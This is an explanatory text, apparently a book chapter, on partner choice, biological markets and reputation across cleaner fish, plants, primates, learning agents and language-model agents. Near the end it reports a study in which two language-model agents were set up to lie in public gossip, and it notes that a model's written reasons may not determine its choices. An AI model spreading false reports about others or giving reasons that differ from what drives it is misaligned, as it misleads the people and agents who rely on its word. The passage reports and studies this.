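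To follow the rule "leave after a bad round", a player needs to know only its last payoff. It stays after a payoff of 2 and leaves after a payoff of −1. This requires level 1 at most. If partners stay in one place, an animal could behave the same way at level 0 by avoiding places where it had fared badly.

Leaving also ends the retaliation that a single mistake sets off between tit-for-tat players. But the player that leaves has to search for a new partner too. With *w* at 0.9 and *f* at 1/3, it can expect to lose 3 in the search, even though its old partner may only have made a mistake. When partners are scarce, the threat of leaving is therefore a strong deterrent, but a player that carries it out also loses a lot. The search may be harder than the size of the population suggests. Bshary and Noë point out in *Marine cleaning mutualisms provide new insights in biological market dynamics*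 that cooperative pairs stay together while poor helpers lose their partners. The players looking for a partner will then include more than their share of cheats.

### Biological markets

An animal with several possible partners can leave a bad one, but it can also compare them, prefer the best and play them off against each other. Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein developed biological market theory in the mid-1990s to describe such situations. The theory treats cooperating organisms as traders of different classes, such as flowering plants and the insects that pollinate them. It assumes that both classes benefit from exchanging goods or services but have conflicting interests over the rate of exchange. It also assumes that members of one class compete for access to the other, and that each trader prefers the partner with the best offer.

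The give-or-keep game fixes the size of a gift, so it can test whether players cooperate but not on what terms. In a market the terms vary, and a trader should get more in return when it has something better to offer or when its service becomes scarce. Triki, Li Richter and colleagues (2025), in *The interplay between satiation and temptation*, cite two experiments that fit the prediction about scarcity. Some butterfly larvae feed sugary secretions to ants that protect them, and they offer more when few ants are around. Vervet monkeys groomed a group member more when experimenters had made it the only one that could provide good food than when a second monkey could provide it too.

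Some markets need no defence against cheats. In certain bird species, an older male lets a yearling male join him on his territory because the pair may attract an extra female. The yearling would gain by taking over the territory, but females find its immature plumage unattractive, and it can't moult until the season is over. Because the yearling can't cheat, the host doesn't need to know the yearling's intentions.

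### Plants and fungi that respond to their suppliers

A soybean plant can stop supporting root bacteria that give it no nitrogen, though it can't leave them. In *Host sanctions and the legume-rhizobium mutualism*, Toby Kiers and colleagues (2003) forced bacteria to cheat by replacing the air around the roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen, which left almost no nitrogen to fix. They did this with whole plants, half of a plant's root system and single nodules. At all three scales, the bacteria that fixed no nitrogen reproduced about half as much as those that did. Measurements suggested that the plant was letting less oxygen into the unproductive nodules.

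The bacteria belonged to a normally cooperative strain, so the plant must have responded to the missing nitrogen and not to a mark that distinguishes cheats. Its response is level 1. Biologists usually call this a sanction, but *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism* (Bshary and Grutter, 2005) describes it as passive partner choice. The plant takes on many partners at once and continues to invest in the ones that supply nitrogen.

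Plants and root fungi can both favour partners that provide more, though neither has a brain. In *Reciprocal rewards stabilize cooperation in the mycorrhizal symbiosis* (2011), Kiers and colleagues found that plants sent more carbon to fungi that supplied more phosphorus, and that the fungi sent more phosphorus to roots that supplied more carbon. The exchange rate can also shift in ways that resemble bargaining. According to Bshary and Noë, root fungi store nitrogen where the plant can't reach it, which changes the supply of a nutrient the plant needs.

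### The cleaner wrasse and its clients

Animals that trade with many mobile partners face a harder problem. The best-studied case is the cleaner wrasse *Labroides dimidiatus*, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, called clients. Clients come to the cleaner's small territory, or cleaning station, and often spread their fins to invite an inspection. A cleaner has 800 to 3,000 interactions with clients a day. Clients with access to a cleaner grow larger and are less anaemic than those without.

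The conflict arises because the cleaner prefers to eat the mucus that protects a client's skin. A bite of mucus often makes the client jolt, so researchers count jolts as a measure of cheating. Unlike players of the give-or-keep game, most clients can't cheat in return. The cleaner scrapes indiscriminately at the surface of an anaesthetised client.

A client's response to a bite depends on whether it can visit another cleaner. Residents have small home ranges with access to one cleaning station, and they usually chase a cleaner that bites them. Visitors range over several stations. When bitten, they swim off and tend to go elsewhere for their next inspection. They also tend to switch if the cleaner makes them wait while it serves another client, and they are likely to come back if the service was good. Because the cleaner stays at its station, a visitor could make these choices by remembering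 how its last visit there went.

Bshary and Grutter tested whether these responses change what cleaners eat. They gave 24 captive cleaners a choice between prawn, standing in for mucus, and a less popular mixture containing fish flakes, standing in for parasites. The food was on plastic plates that an experimenter could move with a lever. At first, 91 per cent of the items the fish chose were prawn. The researchers then divided the fish into three groups of eight. Whenever a fish ate prawn, the experimenter pulled the plate away in the first group, chased the fish around the tank with it for a second or two in the second, and left it still in the third. After six training sessions, all the fish fed from a plate that did not react. The fish in the first two groups now ate significantly less prawn than before, while the control group ate only prawn until it ran out.

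This is ordinary learning from consequences. A plastic plate has no mind, and the cleaners needed only to connect eating prawn with losing the plate or being chased. Bshary and Grutter attribute the speed of learning to the thousands of interactions a day that cleaners have had in the wild. They conclude that neither fleeing nor punishing has to involve much cognition, at least for vertebrates. Chasing differs from fleeing in that the cleaner must connect the chase with that client for the client to benefit later. Cleaners can recognise individual clients, and after a chase they give the same client better service at its next visit. They also stroke it with their fins, which lowers its stress hormones.

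Noë and Bshary, the two biologists who have done most to apply market theory to this fish, interpret its bites differently. Noë regards a bite as haggling, since a cleaner that takes some mucus may be finding out how much a client will tolerate. Bshary calls it cheating and doubts that visitors leave in order to negotiate. He thinks a bad experience changes the client's preference for that station, and losing food changes the cleaner's later behaviour. His account requires only level 1, and nobody has yet shown that the fish do anything more elaborate.

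### Why visitors come first

Choosing which client to serve first can still be hard for a cleaner fish. If a resident and a visitor arrive together, the cleaner should serve the visitor first, because the resident will wait. In a laboratory version of this problem, a fish sees two plates with equal amounts of food. One plate stays until the fish has eaten from it, but the other is removed unless the fish chooses it first. The fish therefore gets twice as much food by eating from the temporary plate first.

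All six adult cleaners in one study learned this, but most of the chimpanzees, orang-utans and capuchin monkeys failed within 100 trials. Juvenile cleaners also failed, and adults from reefs with few fish did worse than those from crowded reefs, so experience evidently matters. Bshary and Noë report that models of simple reinforcement learning cannot explain the adults' success. A cleaner must also treat "visitor with resident" as a situation with its own rule, and connect its first choice with the food available afterwards.

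A cleaner that serves visitors first behaves as if it predicted that they would otherwise leave, which would be level 3. The prediction is about what a kind of client does, so the cleaner needn't attribute impatience to any client. Triki and Bshary (2021), in *Sex differences in the cognitive abilities of a sex-changing fish species*, also list evidence that cleaners keep track of past interactions. Cleaners may therefore use levels 2 and 3 in this partnership, while their clients manage with less.

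### Hunger and temptation

After researchers removed almost half the cleaners from a reef, the remaining ones served more visiting clients and largely ignored resident ones. Clients did not jolt more often, although market theory suggests that cleaners should cheat more when they are in demand. But each client was cleaned less often and probably carried more parasites.

Triki and colleagues investigated whether hunger could explain this. When cleaners are scarce, each has plenty to eat, and a full cleaner may value another bite of mucus less. Field records of 16 cleaners were consistent with this idea, as residents jolted less when the cleaner had just served at least three visitors in a row for a total of a minute or more. In three laboratory experiments with real clients, cleaners that had eaten five minutes earlier also caused fewer jolts than cleaners that had last eaten the previous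 afternoon, although one of the three client species, a damselfish that seldom jolted anyway, showed no difference.

In one experiment with plates, full cleaners resisted prawn more than hungry ones did. In another they resisted it less, and in a third about equally. The researchers suspected that the flake mixture had varied in how bad it tasted, so they tested mixtures with 10 and 40 per cent flakes. With 40 per cent, which made the prawn more tempting by comparison, full cleaners cheated more than hungry ones. With 10 per cent, hunger made no detectable difference. Strong temptation can therefore make full cleaners cheat more than hungry ones, but the plate evidence that they cheat less under weak temptation comes from an experiment in which nobody had measured the flakes precisely.

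The give-or-keep game helps to explain why being full can either increase or reduce a cleaner's cheating. Food is worth less to a full cleaner, which shrinks both the gain from cheating and the loss from being left. If the gain shrinks faster, cheating becomes less attractive, and if the loss shrinks faster, it becomes more attractive. In either case, the cleaner changes its behaviour without learning anything new about its client.

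### Chimpanzees that choose a helper

Chimpanzees can choose partners by skill. Melis, Hare and Tomasello (2006), in *Chimpanzees Recruit the Best Collaborators*, gave sanctuary chimpanzees in Uganda a tray of food that moved only when both ends of a rope were pulled together. When the ends were too far apart for one chimpanzee to pull both, it could open a door to let in a helper. In a second study, the chimpanzees could choose between two helpers, one much better at the task than the other. After working with both, they recruited the more effective one on a later day.

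This implies that the chimpanzees remembered each helper at least overnight, which is level 2 if the memory combines several attempts and level 1 if it holds only the last. A chimpanzee needn't know whether the poor helper failed because it was clumsy, impatient or uninterested in the food, since a single favourable or unfavourable impression of each helper would have led to the same choice. The experiment also provides little evidence about cheating, because both animals gained when they pulled together and neither could profit by holding back.

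### Learning agents that select their partners

With artificial agents, researchers can add partner choice and change nothing else. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) did this in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, using independent learners that each maximised only its own reward. They played the give-or-keep game with 1 added to each payoff, so two givers got 3 each, two keepers got 1 each, and a keeper paired with a giver got 4 while the giver got 0.

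In each round, every agent first chose a partner. It saw only each candidate's last move, regardless of whom the candidate had played. The chosen agent couldn't refuse, and any number of others could choose it in the same round. The two then played once, each seeing only the other's last move. Every agent used Q-learning to train two neural networks, one for choosing partners and one for playing. Choosing a partner earned no reward in itself.

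When the experimenters paired agents at random, the agents soon learned to keep every time. With selection, their behaviour passed through four phases:

1. For roughly the first 2,500 training episodes, the agents had not learned to select well. A gift did not attract partners, so nearly all of them learned to keep.
2. They then learned to pick agents that had just given, and exploited them. Mutual keeping fell steeply. Agents that gave were now getting more games than the rest.
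3. From about episode 5,000, agents learned to keep against partners that had kept last time, and exploitation declined. By episode 10,000, mutual giving was the most common outcome, and about 90 per cent of the agents that others selected had given in their last game.
4. After about 15,000 episodes, most interactions ended in mutual giving, and most agents played a form of tit-for-tat that copied whatever the partner had last done to anyone.

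Partner choice alone therefore did not produce cooperation. In the second phase, the agents already chose partners well, but they used this ability to find victims. Cooperation grew once potential victims also retaliated. Choosing partners and retaliating are both level 1 abilities here, since each agent knew only one past move of each possible partner.

An agent that retaliated by refusing to give to a cheat looked like a cheat itself in the next round, so others chose it less often. The record of its last move showed that it had refused, but not whether it had a good reason. Agents that always gave avoided this penalty and earned the most during the third phase, while the retaliators limited how much others exploited them.

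Adding a point to each payoff may also have helped. It makes no difference to two players who must play each other, but here agents that others preferred as partners got extra games. An exploited giver earned 0 from each extra game. Under the original payoffs it would have lost 1, so being chosen often in the second phase would have punished giving. More random exploration sped up the phases but left less cooperation at the end. With too little, the agents never reached cooperation, even in twice as many episodes.

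### Adding punishment

Cleaner wrasses sometimes punish each other as well. When a male and a female clean a client together, whichever bites first gets the mucus, but both lose the client if it leaves. According to Soares (2017), in *The Neurobiology of Mutualistic Behavior*, the larger male may chase a female that cheats, and pairs usually provide better service as a result. The male has an interest in punishing her because he can lose a meal when she bites.

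Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, studied whether learning agents would punish, and how punishment would combine with partner selection. They trained groups of five agents for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. At the start of each episode, each agent either selected a partner or received one at random, and kept that partner for all ten rounds. After every game, agents could punish. The two players judged each other in direct punishment, while agents outside the game judged them in third-party punishment.

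Each agent also had a public score, which worked as a level 2 record. Cooperating added 1, defecting subtracted 1, punishing a defector added 2, and punishing a cooperator subtracted 3. Agents that selected their partners saw everyone's scores.

Punishing took 3 points of reward from the target and 10 from the punisher. Under one scheme, an agent that punished a defector got 7 points back, for a net loss of 3. No group learned to punish or to cooperate under this scheme, even with partner selection. Everyone benefits when cheats are punished, so each agent does better by leaving the punishment to others. A better score evidently did not attract enough good partners to make up for the loss.

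This failure seems to conflict with the success of partner selection in the earlier experiment, but several differences in design could explain it. Here, an agent with a bad partner had to stay for ten rounds and had only four partners to choose from. Training may also have been too short. The agents that Anastassacos and colleagues trained took about 2,500 episodes just to begin selecting well, although the two experiments defined an episode differently.

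Under the other scheme, an agent got 12 points for punishing a defector, for a net gain of 2. All the groups then learned to cooperate. Those with both kinds of punishment cooperated most and learned fastest, and third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment. But groups with direct punishment and partner selection earned the most points in total. They learned to punish only defectors, and punished less as defectors became rarer. Where third parties could punish, some agents kept punishing cooperators, which lost points for both the punisher and the punished.

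With direct punishment, partner selection raised the final level of cooperation and removed a cycle in which defection and punishment rose and fell together. But with third-party punishment, alone or combined with direct punishment, groups that selected partners took slightly longer to reach cooperation. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that agents find it harder to learn partner selection and third-party punishment together and make more mistakes on the way, though they did not test this explanation separately. The agents also had help that animals lack, because the experimenters decided which punishments were just and rewarded agents for them.

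### Where leaving fails

Partner choice depends on being able to observe a partner's conduct. A client fish feels a cleaner's bite, and a plant can respond to the nitrogen it gets from a nodule. The artificial agents received accurate records without effort. In the first phase of the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, agents had these records but had not yet learned to use them, so giving brought no advantage. If conduct were hidden, giving would never bring an advantage.

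A short record is also easy to exploit. Dasgupta and Musolesi note that a cheat could give once to attract a partner and then stop giving. The agents in the earlier experiment could not learn to alternate between giving and keeping because they did not see their own last move. The experiment therefore doesn't show that remembering one act would protect a population against more capable cheats. A longer record would help, which is a reason to expect level 2 where cheats can vary their behaviour.

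Leaving is of little use to a client with nowhere else to go, so residents chase cleaners instead. They get service about as good as visitors of the same size do. Predatory clients get excellent service whether or not they can visit other stations, presumably because they might bite a cleaner that bites them. One species of pufferfish swims too poorly to get away. It jolted in every interaction that researchers observed with adult cleaners, which may be living off it as parasites. Partners were never scarce for the artificial agents in the way they can be on a reef, where a popular cleaner may be busy, because an agent could play with everyone who chose it.

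Leaving a cheat deters it least when it moves on anyway, like the player in the give-or-keep game that finds a new partner at once. A related cleaner, *Labroides bicolor*, roams over a large area as an adult. Its clients can't easily avoid it or find it again, and it cheats more than the cleaner that stays at a station. In *The shadow of the future*, Oates, Manica and Bshary (2010) found that it provides better service in the parts of its range it visits most, where it is more likely to meet the same client again soon.

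Even a roaming cleaner has some reason to restrain itself, because a client can leave mid-inspection. *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* (Pessina, Johnstone and colleagues, 2026) models a single encounter between a cleaner and a client that will never meet again. The client benefits less from cleaning as its parasites are removed, so a client with need *k* benefits at a rate of *k* − *t* after time *t*. It leaves when the harm from bites exceeds this benefit. The cleaner does best to bite most at the start, when the client has most to gain by staying, and less as the client becomes more willing to leave.

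Both species behaved as the model predicts. In inspections with at least two jolts, the interval between the first and second jolts was longer than the interval before the first, by about 38 per cent for the stationary species and 89 per cent for the roaming one. In the laboratory, the plate disappeared half the time after a fish ate prawn. Cleaners of both species ate more flakes before their second piece of prawn than before their first, so slower feeding alone does not explain the field result.

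The option to leave can therefore limit cheating within one encounter, though the roaming species still cheats more overall. A client that swims away avoids further bites, but the cleaner's next client does not know about the cheating unless it was watching.

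## Reputation and being watched

A client fish that sees a cleaner bite another client can avoid that cleaner without being bitten itself. It benefits from reputation, which is information about past behaviour that reaches individuals who were not involved. Reputation can sustain cooperation even between partners who will never meet again. One individual helps another, and a third later helps the first because of it, which biologists call indirect reciprocity.

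### Image scoring

In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) simulated 100 players who met in random pairs. One player in each pair could give up a small amount so that the other received ten times as much. Every player began with a score of 0, gained a point for each gift and lost one for each refusal, and everybody could see the scores. Each player inherited a minimum score and helped only players who had at least that score. Players averaged only 2.5 encounters per generation, so hardly any pair met twice, and they left offspring in proportion to their total payoff. After 166 generations, every player's minimum was 0.

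Image scoring is a reputation rule that counts helping as good and refusing as bad, whatever the reason for refusing. A player that uses it works at level 2, because the score records conduct, even if the player took no part in the encounters it is based on.

The give-or-keep game shows how often players need to know a partner's score. Suppose that players change partners every round, and let *q* be the chance that a player knows its partner's score. To keep the sums simple, a player is in good standing if it gave in its last round or has not yet played. Everyone gives unless they know that their partner is in bad standing. A player that follows this rule earns 2 per round. A player that never gives soon has a bad score, so it gets 3 from partners who don't know its score and nothing from those who do. In a long game, following the rule is better if

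2 > 3(1 − *q*), that is, if *q* > 1/3.

In general, the threshold is again *c*/*b*. If there is a chance *w* of another round, the condition becomes *wq* > 1/3, because the player that never gives also earns 3 in its first round. When everybody knows every score, *q* is 1 and the condition is the same as for tit-for-tat, so a public record can replace a long relationship with one partner. Nowak and Sigmund compare their result to the rule for kin selection, in which the relatedness of two individuals must exceed *c*/*b*.

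Cooperation did not last when the simulation included occasional mutations. Once cheats were rare, players that helped everyone did as well as players that checked scores, so the unconditional helpers could become more common by chance. Cheats then returned and exploited them, until players that checked scores took over again. Frequent invasions by cheats made cooperation more robust, presumably because checking scores remained worthwhile.

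### Telling a justified refusal from an unjustified one

Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein objected to image scoring in 2001 because a player who refuses a cheat damages its own reputation. In the give-or-keep game, refusing a cheat saves 1 now. Under image scoring, the refuser also loses 3 in the next round if there is one and the new partner knows about the refusal, so the expected loss is 3*wq*. A bad score deters cheating only if 3*wq* is greater than 1, and in that case a player also does better by giving to a cheat than by refusing. If everyone gave to cheats, a bad score would bring no loss and would no longer deter cheating.

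Mistakes add to the problem. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later models showed that image scoring can't stabilise cooperation if players sometimes fail to make a gift they intended. A player who accidentally refuses to give gets a bad score. The next partner then refuses to give to that player because of the score, gets a bad score too, and so on.

*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an alternative, Robert Sugden's "standing" rule. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by refusing to help a partner who is also in good standing. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa later systematically examined such rules, in which an observer can consider what the player did, the partner's reputation and the player's own earlier reputation. Each of these has two possible values, so there are eight situations to judge as good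 or bad, and 256 possible rules. Ohtsuki and Iwasa found eight rules that sustained cooperation despite errors, which researchers call the leading eight.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* that all eight rules have the same core. Players should help a partner in good standing, and a player in good standing should refuse one in bad standing. This core fixes five of the eight verdicts. Each of the other three can go either way, which gives eight rules. The table compares image scoring with two of them.

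| What the player did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to a partner in good standing | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a partner in good standing | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Gave to a partner in bad standing | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused a partner in bad standing | Bad | Good | Good |

Stern judging, the rule in the last row, removes Leimar and Hammerstein's problem. Refusing to help a cheat saves 1 and doesn't harm the refuser's reputation, while refusing to help a good partner still brings an expected loss of 3*wq*. The rule also penalises players who help cheats. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that it emerged in a model with natural selection both within and between groups.

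An observer can apply any of these rules by looking up labels, without knowing why a player refused, so this is still level 2. A player that would have refused anybody gets a good reputation if its partner happens to be a cheat. Only an observer that inferred motives could tell that player from one that refused on principle.

Partner choice is another way to avoid the objection. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) describes a model in which players could give to anyone in their group or to nobody. Image scoring produced almost complete cooperation when players chose their partners, but cycles of cooperation and defection when the model paired them at random. A player that can choose does not have to refuse a cheat, because it can give to somebody else.

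Human infants may start with something like image scoring and move on to something like stern judging. *The Origin of Social Evaluation, Social Eavesdropping, Reputation Formation, Image Scoring* (Abdai and Miklósi, 2016) reviews an experiment in which infants watched a puppet either help or hinder another that was trying to open a box. The helper or hinderer then dropped a ball, which one puppet gave back and another took away. Five-month-olds preferred the puppet that gave the ball back, whoever had dropped it. When the hinderer had dropped it, eight-month-olds preferred the puppet that took it away. The age at which this change happens is uncertain, because five-month-olds also took context into account in a later study that gave them more time. In a similar test with adults instead of puppets, toddlers did not favour the more helpful adult until they were 26 months old.

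### When opinions differ

The leading eight work well only if everyone agrees on who is good. Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that each player had a public label, as if a central authority watched everybody. In 2018, Christian Hilbe and colleagues studied what happens without public labels. When players form their own opinions from unreliable information, the leading eight become less effective. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that this happens because one disagreement leads to others.

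Suppose two observers use stern judging, and one wrongly believes a player is a cheat. A second player gives to the supposed cheat. The mistaken observer thinks badly of the second player, while the other approves, so they disagree about two players instead of one. If a third player then refuses to give to the second, the observers will disagree about the third player too.

A short calculation shows where this leads. Let *x* be the share of players about whom the two observers disagree. Under stern judging, if they disagree about the partner, they must also disagree about the player who dealt with that partner, unless one of them makes a fresh mistake. Let *e* be the chance of such a mistake. After both have judged everyone afresh, the share is

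*x*′ = *x*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *x*)*e*.

This stops changing only when *x* is 1/2. However rare mistakes are, the observers end up agreeing no more often than if they had tossed coins. A gift is then as likely to earn a bad reputation as a good one, so players have no reason to give.

Image scoring doesn't have this weakness, because an observer who ignores the partner's label can't pass on a mistake about it. Simple standing is less vulnerable than stern judging when most players give, because it approves of giving to anyone. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* finds that the leading eight differ in how fast they recover from a single disagreement. The rules that best distinguish a punisher from a cheat therefore depend most on shared information, and animals without language have few ways to share it.

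### Cleaner fish with an audience

Reef fish have a simpler form of reputation, based on what each client sees for itself. A client arriving at a cleaning station watches the cleaner at work. According to Binning, Rey and colleagues (2017), in *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse*, the client invites an inspection only if it sees the cleaner cooperating. For the cleaner, *q* is roughly the chance that its next client was watching. The client needs only level 1, since it responds to the cleaner's last act towards another fish. Leimar and Hammerstein's objection does not apply here, because the client has no reputation to lose by swimming away.

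Early experiments found that cleaners serve their current client better when a bystander is present, but these experiments all used cleaners from reefs with many fish. Later work found that cleaners from a sparsely populated reef typically ignored the audience. At the two sites that Binning and colleagues compared, the busier reef had about 158 client fish per 100 square metres and the quieter one 53. Laboratory tests suggest that cleaners from quiet reefs don't adjust to an audience even when they would benefit from doing so. This fits a learned response, because a cleaner that bites in front of other clients loses its next meals, and on a busy reef it has many opportunities to connect the two. A cleaner can follow the rule "bite less when another client is near" just by noticing that the other client is there, which is level 1.

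Some cleaner fish seem to use an audience to cheat. They stroke small resident clients with their fins, which attracts larger clients, and then bite the larger ones. Researchers call this tactical deception, the use of a signal outside its normal context to the receiver's disadvantage. Females do it most, mainly in the spawning season, when they need more energy.

Binning and colleagues injected cleaners with the stress hormone cortisol to imitate this need. Treated cleaners from the busy reef stroked small clients more than untreated ones did, and they bit large clients more often than small ones. Treated cleaners from the quiet reef bit small clients more. So cortisol alone does not produce the deceptive pattern, and experience on a busy reef may be necessary. But on the busy reef the difference in biting came mainly from fewer bites to small clients, so it is unclear whether large clients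 were worse off. The study covered only two sites, so something other than the number of fish could explain the contrast. Binning and colleagues note that animals may learn to deceive through operant conditioning, without attributing beliefs to others.

Young cleaners can also learn from an adult's mistakes. In *Juvenile cleaner fish can socially learn the consequences of cheating*, Truskanov, Emery and Bshary (2020) let ten juveniles watch an adult feed from a plate that the experimenter pulled away when the adult ate prawn, which cleaners prefer to flakes. Ten others saw the plate come and go, but a barrier kept the adult from it. When the juveniles then fed from such plates themselves, those that had watched the adult feed ate more flakes. The number of flakes the adult had eaten made no detectable difference, so the juveniles had apparently learned the consequence of cheating instead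 of copying the adult.

Watching can also encourage exploitation. In a second experiment, 19 juveniles saw adults feed from two kinds of plate, one that tolerated cheating and one that fled or chased the adult. The juveniles then preferred the tolerant kind, but showed no preference if a barrier had stopped the adults from feeding. In a third experiment, they ignored an adult's arbitrary preference for one colour of plate. A client that tolerates bites may therefore get a reputation as an easy victim. The juveniles needed a record of how each kind of plate reacts, which is level 2 at most.

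### Do cleaners know what a partner can see?

McAuliffe, Drayton and colleagues (2021), in *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see*, claim that cleaners do more than notice an audience. Their study relied on the fact that males chase female partners that bite a shared client. If females know what males can see (level 4), they should cheat more when the male's view is blocked.

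In Study 1, which used 12 pairs, a female fed from a plate with 12 flake items and 2 pieces of prawn while the male waited behind a partition, which was transparent in some rounds and opaque in others. The experimenters removed the plate as soon as she ate prawn, then let the male in and watched whether he punished her. Females ate an average of 4.5 flake items before eating prawn when the male was visible and 3.6 when he was not, so they cheated sooner when he was hidden. Most females showed this difference.

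The opaque partition stopped the male and female from seeing each other, so her behaviour could have depended on whether he was present or on whether he could see her. In similar experiments with monkeys, a barrier can hide a rival's face and leave the body in view, but McAuliffe and colleagues could not build an equivalent for fish. They argue that an automatic reaction to the partition is unlikely because females with more punitive partners changed their behaviour more (a correlation of 0.64). But a female whose partner often chases her also has more opportunity to associate seeing a male with being chased, so simple association predicts the same correlation.

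In Study 2, with 11 pairs, the female chose between a plate behind a transparent barrier and one behind an opaque barrier, while the male waited behind his own partition. She could hide by feeding behind the opaque barrier if his partition was transparent, but if it was opaque, he couldn't see her anyway and her choice should not have mattered. In the first block of 12 trials, females chose the opaque barrier more often when the male was visible, as the researchers had predicted. In the second block, this preference reversed.

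McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that females began by taking the male's view into account and then adjusted to what males actually did. Males punished more when the female had fed behind the opaque barrier, whether or not they could have seen her. In Study 1, they also punished quick cheats without having seen the offence. The researchers suspect that a female behaves differently after cheating and that the male notices this when they reunite. On a reef, this cue might fade because partners may stay apart for longer and new clients distract them, so hiding could still be worthwhile. Punishment explains why females moved away from the opaque barrier, but it less easily explains why the move depended on whether the male was visible, since males punished in both conditions.

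A simpler account needs only level 1. A female that has learned to cheat less when a male is in view, and to feed where she can't see him, would behave as females did in Study 1 and in the first block of Study 2. To distinguish this from level 4, an experimenter would need a barrier that lets the female see the male but hides her from him, or a version of Heyes's test with goggles. Under either account, females cheat less in front of the male. Knowing exactly what he can see would mainly help a female find safe moments to cheat.

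### Learning agents with public labels

Even perfect public labels are not enough to make artificial agents cooperate. In 2021 Anastassacos and colleagues gave Q-learning agents public reputations in a version of the give-or-keep game. Cooperation did not arise until they either added agents with a fixed strategy or gave the learners an extra reward, according to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026).

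As in the repeated game without labels, agents gain nothing by giving until others reward it. Fixed agents can provide that reward. Suppose a share *s* of the population consists of fixed agents that give only to partners in good standing, while everyone else keeps. A good label is then worth 3*s* in the next round, so a far-sighted learner gains by giving if *s* is above 1/3. In a population made up only of new learners, *s* starts at about 0, which is too low for giving to bring a gain.

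Another way to supply the missing incentive is to build in concern for others. In *Emergence of cooperation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed 10,000 Q-learning agents on a grid, where each played with its four neighbours. Each agent learned from a mixture of its own payoff and its neighbours' average payoff, and the neighbours' payoff counted for more when their reputations were better. These agents therefore used level 2 records to decide how much to care about others, whereas Mohamed and colleagues' agents cared by a fixed amount.

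Zhao and colleagues found that their agents all came to cooperate when the temptation to cheat was low, but that cooperation collapsed abruptly above a threshold. They measured temptation as the extra payoff from cheating a cooperator, divided by the payoff from mutual cooperation. The agents always reached full cooperation when this fraction was 0.42 or lower, and at 0.47 the outcome depended on the random starting conditions. The fraction is 1/2 in the give-or-keep game, so the agents would probably end up keeping. The agents also cooperated only if they learned slowly and valued future rewards highly.

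### Predicting how a reputation will spread

Lin and colleagues designed an agent that predicts how its conduct will affect its reputation. Ordinary learners have difficulty because the effects of a gift are indirect. The recipient reports on the gift, the report changes the giver's reputation, and the reputation changes how much a later partner gives. A learner that observes only its own acts and total reward has to find this connection among everything else that happened.

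The agent makes the connection explicit by modelling each of the others. From public observations, it fits one function to predict how much another agent gives and a second to predict what that agent will report about a gift. It then holds these functions fixed and uses them to simulate games. Because the functions are smooth, it can calculate how a slight change in its own giving or reporting would affect its total reward, by tracing the effect through every report and reputation in between. Lin and colleagues call this quantity the reciprocity gradient, and the agent uses it to change its behaviour in the direction that increases its reward. This is level 3 because the agent predicts what others will do without needing to represent what they think.

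In the main test, the learner met one agent that never gave and another that gave more when both its own reputation and its partner's were high. The learner had to give selectively and report in a way that kept up the cooperative agent's reputation. It earned 99 per cent of what full cooperation would have brought, as did a version with direct access to the other agents' workings. Ordinary learners settled on giving almost nothing. When the agents could no longer meet repeatedly, the learner using the new method earned 79 per cent and still gave selectively, but its reports no longer varied with what others had done.

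Prediction was useful because the best action depended on the partner. Against many standard populations, including some that follow leading-eight rules, a single fixed response such as always giving is best, and simple learners found it too. The other agents followed fixed rules, so the experiment shows that a learner can join a society with a working reputation system but doesn't show that learners can create one. In a prisoner's dilemma against two agents that used stern judging, the learner that used prediction also exploited partners in good standing to get the highest payoff.

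### Language models that gossip

Agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, may not need to discover the value of a good reputation, because the human writing they learned from often describes it. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested whether such agents would cooperate without a central record. The agents played a form of the give-or-keep game in which one player at a time decides whether to give, and no pair meets twice. They were told to maximise their own long-term payoff. In one condition, the recipient also sent a public message about each decision, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism.

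The table shows the share of decisions in which the agents gave when the game had no fixed end, averaged over five runs. Zhu and colleagues class the last four models as reasoning models, which are better at working through a problem.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
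| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

Reasoning models behaved roughly as theory predicts. Without gossip, only the two players in a round know what happened, so *q* is effectively 0 and self-interested players should keep. Truthful gossip raises *q* to 1, so cooperation can be stable if players value the next round at least *c*/*b* times as much as the present one. Reasoning models gave less when the researchers made future rewards count for less, and they rarely gave when the game had a known last round, even with gossip. Some chat models gave in those games too, although they would have earned more by keeping. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

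Zhu and colleagues tested dishonest gossip by adding two agents that never gave, praised each other and accused everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the two liars, because they checked messages against their own experience and gave less to those who repeatedly refused to give. Replacing the messages with a 1 or 0 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents shared a convention about which number meant good, and several models did worse with the numbers even when they had that convention.

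A log of messages about past conduct is a level 2 model. The agents also wrote reflections before acting, and the cooperative ones mentioned that a good reputation would encourage others to help them. Read literally, these reflections predict others' behaviour (level 3) and perhaps represent what others believe about the agent (level 5). But the reasons a model writes down may not determine its choice. Removing the memory of earlier reflections hurt some weaker models, but cooperation did not generally depend on that memory, so the log may explain most of the cooperation.

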